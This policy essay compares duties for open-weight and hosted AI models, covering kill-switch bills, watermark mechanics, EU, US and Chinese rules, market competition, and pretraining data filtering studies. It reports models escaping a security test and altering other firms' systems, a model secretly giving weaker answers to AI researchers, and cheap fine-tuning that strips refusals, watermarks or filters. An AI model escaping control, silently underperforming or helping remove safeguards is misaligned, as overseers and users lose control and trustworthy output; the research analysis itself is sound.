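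Only a host can do most of this, and the draft applies only to hosts. It covers a company only if the company operates the system, offers it to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Training the system must also have used more than $100 million of computing. A laboratory that only published weights would fall outside the definition. Lieu has also pointed to hosted systems when arguing for the bill. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* (2026), he told CNBC in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

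The department would update the definitions every year, so it could change the coverage. It would have to consider, among other factors, how developers make weights available. The draft does not specify whether open release should count for or against coverage, so a later rule could extend coverage to open-weight developers.

The draft can also cover a company that did not train the model. A cloud company that earned $500 million from somebody else's open-weight model would need a shutdown switch for it. The company could easily build one, but customers could move to another host with the same weights.

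The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June order against Fable and Mythos, but the bill fits neither well. The draft excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models escaped. However, the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and Broadband Breakfast notes that one of the models was unreleased.

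The Fable order came after a customer found a way around the filters. The draft mostly lists incidents in which a system acts against its makers' wishes, such as resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities or causing at least ten deaths. Officials would probably have struggled to fit Amazon's report into that list.

Foreign governments were already uneasy about American control over AI. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

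### How a program adds a watermark

Laws on marking AI-generated content, some already in force, also tend to assume that a provider stays in charge. The difficulty comes from where the mark is made.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The program that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. In a well-known method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the program changes the scores just before it picks. It uses a key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then adds a bonus, δ, to the green ones:

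new score = old score + δ, for green tokens only

The division changes with each token, so a reader is unlikely to notice anything, but the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a detector with the key can calculate

z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G is how many are green. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If it has 130, z is about 4.2, a result that chance would produce less than once in 50,000 texts.

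The program that runs the weights adds the bonus, so somebody who has downloaded the weights can use a different program or set δ to zero, and the model works as well as before. The same is true of many image generators. The code that came with the first public version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 added an invisible mark to each finished picture, and users could prevent this by deleting a line. If the mark is trained into the weights, deleting a line no longer removes it, but such marks weaken when people fine-tune the model or merge it with another.

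Providers can also use an industry standard called C2PA to attach signed metadata that records where a file came from. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the signature reveals tampering but does not prevent anyone from removing the metadata.

### California's marking laws

California has changed its marking law twice since passing it, so many published summaries are out of date.

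| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California enacts SB 942, the AI Transparency Act |
| October 2025 | AB 853 delays the Act and adds duties for platforms and device makers |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers' duties begin |
| 30 September 2026 | SB 1000 takes effect immediately and rewrites several of those duties |
| 1 January 2027 | AB 853's duties for hosting platforms and large online platforms begin |

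From August, a provider had to offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, according to the National Law Review. Text did not need a hidden mark. The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible, according to a CalMatters digest. This standard applies to the finished picture or recording, so a mark that survives cropping and compression could meet it even though anyone running the model could stop the program from adding the mark.

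As passed in 2024, SB 942 required a provider that licensed its system to a third party to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add marks. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. According to TechInformed, government lawyers could sue a licensee that kept using it. Each violation of the Act carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day that a provider is in violation counts separately.

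This works for a business customer with a signed contract and an account, but not for a common open licence such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss. That licence lets anyone modify the software and describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. If an image model had the same licence, its developer could not lawfully revoke the permission because somebody had deleted the watermarking line. The developer would also seldom know about the deletion, since people can download a model anonymously and change it in private.

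A developer could write a new licence that makes marking a condition of use. This licence would not meet the usual definition of open source, which requires freedom to modify. It would let the developer sue a company that openly ignored the condition, but would do little to stop anonymous users from ignoring it.

SB 1000 rewrote the licensee rules, so developers should check the amended text before relying on the 96-hour procedure. It also removed the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The law covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that people in California can publicly access. A student who publishes a customised image generator could therefore have some of the same duties as Google, including providing a detection tool.

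AB 853 separately bars hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face, from knowingly offering a generative system that does not add the disclosures the Act requires, starting in January 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A California Legislature analysis defines a hosting platform as a site or application that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, free or paid.

Sites can carry out this duty because they can remove pages, but it is less clear what they should look for. A model's weights don't mark its output unless the developer trained them to, and the program that would otherwise add the mark may be in a different repository. A site could reasonably check whether the code supplied with an image model marks images by default, and act on complaints about altered versions. Because the duty applies only to sites that act "knowingly", they probably don't have to test every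 upload, but they may also avoid looking too closely.

### The European Union's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose model whether the provider hosts the model or publishes its weights. The Act relaxes some requirements for open models. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, describes these exceptions.

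To qualify for the European exemption, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that permits access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and it must not charge for the release. Kimi K3's licence might not qualify, since it requires large firms that sell access to sign a separate agreement. A clause that forbids users to remove a watermark could also disqualify a release, so a developer that writes its licence to comply with California law might lose the exemption.

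A developer that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it does not need a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act's marking rule, which covers text as well as images, audio and video, has no exemption for open-source systems.

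The exemption disappears if a model presents "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers often estimate that number with a simple formula:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is almost four times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the European Commission can give the same classification to a smaller model with similar abilities.

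Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Once a developer has released the weights, protecting them from theft serves little purpose, and its incident reports depend on what other people tell it. It can still assess the risks before release, as it could for a hosted model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

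OpenMined notes that none of these powers can bring back downloaded copies. The Commission could still make the developer take down its own page, correct its documentation, publish a safer version or pay a fine, which might influence the next release.

People who modify a model can become its providers, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. A company that adapts a model to its own documents will stay far below that threshold. Someone who removes the model's refusals for a few dollars will too, a gap that SB 1047 also left.

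### American and Chinese rules on releasing weights

The United States has no general law against publishing model weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended against restricting them, though it wanted to keep the option of doing so later. The Trump administration treated open models as a strategic asset in its 2025 AI plan.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a voluntary review. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), companies may submit their strongest models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. OpenMined reports that within weeks officials nevertheless used the review to delay releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that this pressure was pushing some developers towards releasing open weights, which nobody can force them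 to switch off.

The US government's AI risk review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, it misses the models for which testing before release matters most, because a later fix will not reach every copy.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and the software to run it at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer advice but not block the release. The bill covers models that show dangerous abilities or "could be modified to exhibit" them. This test suits open-weight models because it applies even if the model refuses dangerous requests.

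The bill's penalty suits open-weight developers less well. A developer that skipped the step would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the agency's guidance. If downloaded copies count as available, withdrawing an open-weight model would not stop the fine from growing. King & Spalding considered the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

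Export law offers another way to control weights. The ENFORCE Act, a bill that Representative Michael McCaul and others introduced in May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clear authority to require licences for exporting AI systems that threaten national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A licence normally permits exports to particular recipients or countries, but anyone can download weights from a public website, so a licence requirement would have effectively banned open release unless the government was willing to approve exports to everyone.

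China's draft rules of 16 October 2026 treat open and hosted models quite differently from that. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. In June, by contrast, the US government treated foreigners' access to Fable as an export.

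The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Kimi K3's weights, which anyone can already download, should therefore be exempt. A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so the first release might need a licence. That would let Beijing decide whether to allow the release while it can still control the model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

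China's main rules on generative AI apply to public services inside the country, whether the model is open or closed. A Chinese host can maintain the filtering these rules require, but users abroad can remove the restrictions from downloaded weights.

### Should open and closed models have the same duties?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the same safety requirements for hosted and open-weight models. He argues that publishing a model's weights is a business choice and should not excuse the developer from reducing foreseeable risks. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. Releasing the weights would let more people run 1.2, so it would be odd to test 1.1 rigorously and skip testing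 1.2.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. His critics reply that a ban comes too late for published weights. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world "in minutes" and that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. The largest models take longer than that, but they still spread faster than any government is likely to investigate a model and issue an order. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes, for example, would take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

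In response, MacCarthy compares AI to guns and child abuse images, which governments ban even though some people break the law. Most users would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. A ban would drive the model underground, and ordinary businesses would not want to use it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right points.

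This answer is persuasive for large models and casual misusers. Few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3, so removing the model from American clouds would end most American use. The answer is much weaker for a small model that fits on a gaming card, or for a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. The ban would also take Kimi K3 away from defenders such as Hugging Face. MacCarthy accepts that companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction are the main gap, and hopes that cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons could close it.

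He is less convincing when he argues that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. A host can vet the data customers use for fine-tuning and close the accounts of those who misuse it. Distillation leaves the original model's filters in place and produces a separate model, which may be weaker.

The objection about recall does not defeat his main proposal, because a developer can test a model and fix any problems while it still has the only copy. But if legislators also give open and closed models identical duties after release, open-weight developers will be unable to perform some of them and could comply only by not publishing. A legislature that wants that result should vote on it openly instead of reaching it through a shutdown clause.

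## Effects on competition and open developers

Open developers can find it harder to compete even where no law bans open weights. A safety rule can cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A host can forbid its customers from training a rival model, and a cautious buyer may accept only a hosted service. Any of these could leave the market to a few large companies. Researchers have good figures on prices and market shares, but much less evidence that safeguards affected either.

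### Prices and market shares

Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of its traffic and earned over 95% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much as open models on average.

Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on tests. They extrapolated from a marketplace with under 1% of the market. They also compared models only on price and test scores, so their figure may include money that customers had good reason to spend, such as on reliability. Nagle works with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and has publicly defended open weights.

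Use has since shifted towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter at three dates:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
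| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' closed models handled almost forty times as much traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, but their share fell because traffic to other models grew faster. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the share probably fell less among companies that buy directly from a provider.

Price explains only part of people's choice of model. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use across the models it covered. Open models are also not always the cheapest. In Taboga's figures, xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model, cost the least to run on the same set of tests, at $640, compared with $712 for GLM-5.2, $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5.

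### One small team's costs

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the costs of a small team that uses AI to turn the mathematics in a book into proofs a computer can check. The team gave two units of this work to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and estimated what the same work would have cost with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It also estimated the cost of a month of continuous work at API prices. The table's monthly figure for the open-weight model assumes that the cost ratio between the two models stays the same.

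| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model, through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Two units of work | $26.68 | $4.24 |
| A month of continuous work | About $70,000 | About $11,000 |
| Six personal subscriptions for a month | $1,200, with limits on use | Not applicable |

At API prices, the open-weight model would save the team about $59,000 a month. Subscriptions to hosted models are even cheaper, as long as the team stays within their limits. The team doubts that providers will keep prices so low, and an open-weight alternative would protect it if they rose.

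Open weights also take staff time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace API fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. On the two units of work, the saving was $22, which could pay for less than an hour of an engineer's time. At $59,000 a month, the saving could pay for several engineers. This team also has the unusual advantage that its software rejects faulty proofs automatically. A company that uses AI to write to customers would have to check the letters itself.

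Some researchers need the best hosted models as well as open ones. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) praises open models for their price and privacy but describes them as less useful for theoretical physics. It warns that universities would put theorists at a disadvantage by making them rely on open models alone.

### The cost of complying with rules

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. That would be 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends €2 million, but 0.04% for a laboratory that spends €1 billion. The paper also cites an estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. Both forecasts were made before most of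 the Act applied, and neither measures the cost of safeguards on the most capable models.

Legislators can spare small developers by exempting models below a threshold. Most AI thresholds are based on the amount of computing used in training, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), while California's vetoed SB 1047 also considered the cost of that computing. A developer that can afford enough computing to cross such a threshold can probably afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance will be a small fraction of such a developer's costs.

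*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep companies that adapt other people's models out of the market or drive them from it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a mathematical analysis of who should bear safety duties, raises the concern that placing them all on specialist companies could burden the "little guy" and slow adoption. These are predictions rather than observed effects, but the mechanism is easy to see. A company that builds on a hosted model gets the provider's filters with it, while one that runs open weights has to set up its own.

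Extra costs might also discourage developers from publishing weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. Developers therefore publish mainly for long-term gains. A new duty would add to the short-term loss, but nobody has shown how large the added cost would have to be to change a developer's decision.

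### Fable's limit on AI development

A host can also decide what customers build. On 10 June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's new Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to people working on advanced AI. The original text of Anthropic's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, confirmed this and said that users would not see the safeguard. It would work by changing the user's prompt or using "steering vectors", which alter the model's internal activations as it runs.

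Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or measure its abilities fairly. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called a model that secretly became less intelligent "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic backed down within 48 hours. Its corrected *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, describes a visible switch to an older Opus model, as with Fable's other filters. The classifiers target work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, and Anthropic expected them not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

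Anthropic cited safety, saying it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical barrier was needed because the terms did little to stop the people most willing to break them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that competitors' researchers are hard to identify because so many AI researchers use Claude for programming.

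The safeguard may slow dangerous development, but it also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 for AI research while outsiders could not use Fable, which has the same underlying model, for similar work. A small open-weight developer probably loses more than OpenAI or Google, which can use their own strong models instead. The loss is limited because Opus still answers these requests. There are no figures on how many projects the safeguard delayed.

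### What buyers and insurers want

Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies often need documented data handling, protection against legal claims and a company they can sue. As Taboga notes, model weights downloaded from a website provide none of these. This gives them a reason to choose a hosted service, but not necessarily a closed model, because a company that hosts open models can sign the same kind of contract. These requirements mainly disadvantage people who want to run a model themselves and developers who publish weights without offering any service.

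The evidence for this effect comes mostly from the reasons customers give. Nagle and Yue list trust, switching costs and wariness of foreign models among the possible reasons closed models dominate, but could not separate their effects. Some companies switch when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

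Insurers may push customers towards hosted models, but this is still conjecture. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers could act as private regulators of leading AI developers, tightening or relaxing their safety requirements as they learn more about the risks. An insurer might charge more to cover an open-weight model because nobody can recall it, but it might also charge less for a model that runs offline because a hospital's data would never leave the building.

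### The open-weights letter

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 turned these concerns into a political campaign. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, including by sanctioning laboratories accused of copying American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A group of technology companies responded on 24 July with a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land (2026) counted 77 initial signatories. A later version of the letter lists more than 200, but Anthropic is not among them.

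| Some of the signatories | Their commercial interest |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | They sell chips to people who run models |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | They rent out computers to run models on |
| Fireworks, Baseten, Hugging Face | They host or distribute open models |
| Meta, Mistral | They publish weights |
| OpenAI, Google | They sell closed models and also publish some open ones |
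| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | They invest in start-ups, many of which use open models |

Taboga explains that many large companies benefit from free models because a company that controls something scarce, such as chips or a customer relationship, gains when the products people use with it become cheaper. Nvidia, for example, can sell the same chips whether they run Claude or Kimi.

The signatories argue that open weights create competition at every level of the industry and keep customers from being locked into one provider. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that more people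 examining a model will find more of its flaws.

OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter, which doesn't oblige them to publish their best models, though they might seem to have the most to lose from free competitors. Smaller companies had more at stake. Two days earlier, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies had warned in their own letter that cutting off foreign models would "entrench incumbents". According to the Atlantic Council, they cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered Y Combinator's own network, so the share may differ elsewhere.

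### Amodei's reply

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In an essay that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse the models are likely to be criminals and terrorists rather than legitimate American businesses.

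Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to that. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may increase this second risk, in his view. He proposed three measures:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
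- deter large-scale distillation of American models
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights can increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign would take years. This is a good reply to an argument based on software, where defenders can often fix a flaw within days. It does not show that any current open-weight model is that dangerous, a question Amodei wanted tests to settle.

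His distinction would not restrict most open models, but it could still greatly affect competition. Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model had the same dangerous knowledge of biology. The hosted model might pass because of its filters while the open one failed, as under SB 1047's duty of care. Open developers could then publish anything except the most capable models, which compete most directly with Anthropic's.

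Some people with no model to sell also favour restriction. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compared open release of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain, according to Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. The independent proposal in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would use the same tests to decide what developers must do as their models become more capable and who may obtain those capabilities. Current safety frameworks set out developers' obligations but contain little about access.

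### Could restricting access reduce safety?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that for most countries, a downloaded model may be the only advanced AI they can run and adapt themselves. Most countries cannot train a leading model. Only 30 have public cloud regions that offer AI chips, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power.

If governments restrict such models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to obtain them through informal channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity would move to places where nobody can audit it. Restrictions would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because researchers have removed the safety training of a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20.

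The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions make things worse overall. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither figure measures how many people gave up. If a restriction stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers and drove the other one to use hidden channels, safety could still improve. The paradox would hold if most of the people who gave up were harmless, while the dangerous ones found another source and became harder to detect.

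Gomes would keep weights widely available and put controls in the chips instead. Large training runs would produce signed records, the most capable models would run only on approved devices, and chips would lose some capabilities if they missed a regular check-in. This would bring back a central operator. A university in Brazil could download the model but would depend on whoever approved its chips, although Gomes wants regional bodies to share that power. Restricting the most capable models to approved devices would also end open release, as people now understand it, for those models.

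### Do safety rules serve incumbents?

Economists have long suspected that large companies use regulation to keep out competitors, a theory known as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to technology companies and quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture because officials know less about AI than the companies do, and a few companies have most of the resources.

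If AI safety rules burdened small developers more than large ones, small developers would leave the market while large ones stayed. Incumbents would lobby for duties that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and closed models would gain market share. Researchers could look for these effects by counting open-weight releases just above and just below a legal threshold, before and after the law took effect.

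Some of the evidence fits. Fable's safeguard hinders competitors, and two of Amodei's three measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, whatever his motives. But several facts point the other way:

- The market was concentrated before most AI safety rules applied. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes this to the cost of development, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and to the need for computing power, skilled staff and data.
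- The leading American companies' share of OpenRouter traffic fell sharply in 2026, as governments were becoming more involved in AI.
- OpenAI and Google signed a letter against restricting their open competitors.
- The US government's order of June 2026 forced Anthropic, a large closed provider, to withdraw its best models.

Investors also seemed to think the closed companies had other protection. Taboga found that in the days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese open-weight developers Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Other news affected prices that week, but the pattern suggests an open model can hurt other open developers most, because they have less to sell besides the model.

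The general claim that safety rules exist to serve incumbents is therefore poorly supported. The narrower claim that a company can use a safeguard it controls in ways that also help its business is better supported. Removing every safety rule would not make the market competitive. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it needs, and that open models only partly solve this because people still need computers to run them.

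### Dependence on Chinese models

Ramaswamy and Perault, who work at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, report that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. They also write that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study of OpenRouter, so it covers only a small part of the market.

Ramaswamy and Perault partly blame American policy for American companies' reluctance to publish model weights, because legislators and researchers proposed licences and other restrictions on open models after ChatGPT's release in 2022. This explanation is possible but hard to prove, because most of the proposals failed and the companies also had a commercial reason to sell access instead. Brookings similarly predicts that future rules penalising open weights in the United States would leave other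 countries to lead in them.

A ban on Chinese models would reduce the dependence directly, but it would be hard to define. An author writing for the Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. The author works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but any legislator drafting a ban would have to answer the same questions.

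The risk also depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends requests to a Chinese provider, Chinese law may require the provider to cooperate with state intelligence. Running the weights on its own computers avoids this, but the company still relies on the developer for the next version, and China's draft export rules could give the government some control over its release. American rules that discouraged open releases would increase this dependence, because American open-weight models already trail the leading Chinese ones.

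## Safeguards applied before a model is released

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it has as much control over the model as any company that hosts one. It can choose what the model learns, modify a test copy to see what a criminal could do with it, and withhold the weights if the results are alarming.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind AISI's report that data filtering resists hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added later. The researchers wanted a model that knew very little about the biology behind biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

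Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and removed those that seemed dangerous. It needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

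The researchers also tried removing every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents, many of them harmless. In the final stage of training, adding the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9% to 5%.

Researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, each on 550 billion tokens. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version, and their general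 knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably suffer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker would, on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous subjects.

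This is probably because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, not just remove its refusals. The models in this experiment were weak for their size and had not been trained as chatbots, so a leading model might behave differently.

### The cost of undoing a filter

Ten thousand training steps take little compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost under $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues used documents and questions that had cost over $200,000 to produce and covered only a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They suspect that getting good data would be the attacker's main obstacle, but nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

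The protein study, from October 2026, compared models of up to three billion parameters trained on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, the missing sequences are easy to get from public databases, and fine-tuning on them restored the largest model's lost performance for at most about $80 of computing.

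Most of the average decline in the model's ability to predict mutations also came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. A developer that checked only the average could easily miss that the filter had almost no effect on predictions for a particular virus.

Two other trials from 2026 tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer who wants both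 safeguards may be able to combine them.

Glarou and Jaggi used the removed documents as a lesson in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which reduce the model's prediction error L, DETER takes one that increases the error on removed medical documents, L_F. In simplified form, with θ for the model's weights:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_F(θ)

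Here ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, η sets the step size, and c makes the suppression steps larger than the ordinary ones. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 | 390,000 |
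| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

DETER's advantage grows quickly with model size, which is promising for larger models. The absolute amounts are still small, since two million tokens would fill only about twenty books. These totals are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on answering questions. DETER also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted them to retain.

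Honest users can also undo a filter this way. A vaccine laboratory could use its own papers to teach a filtered model the virology it lacks, about as easily as an attacker with the same papers could.

### When the model can look things up

A filtered model's main weakness is that it can still use a dangerous paper supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers. A model with a search tool could find such a paper itself.

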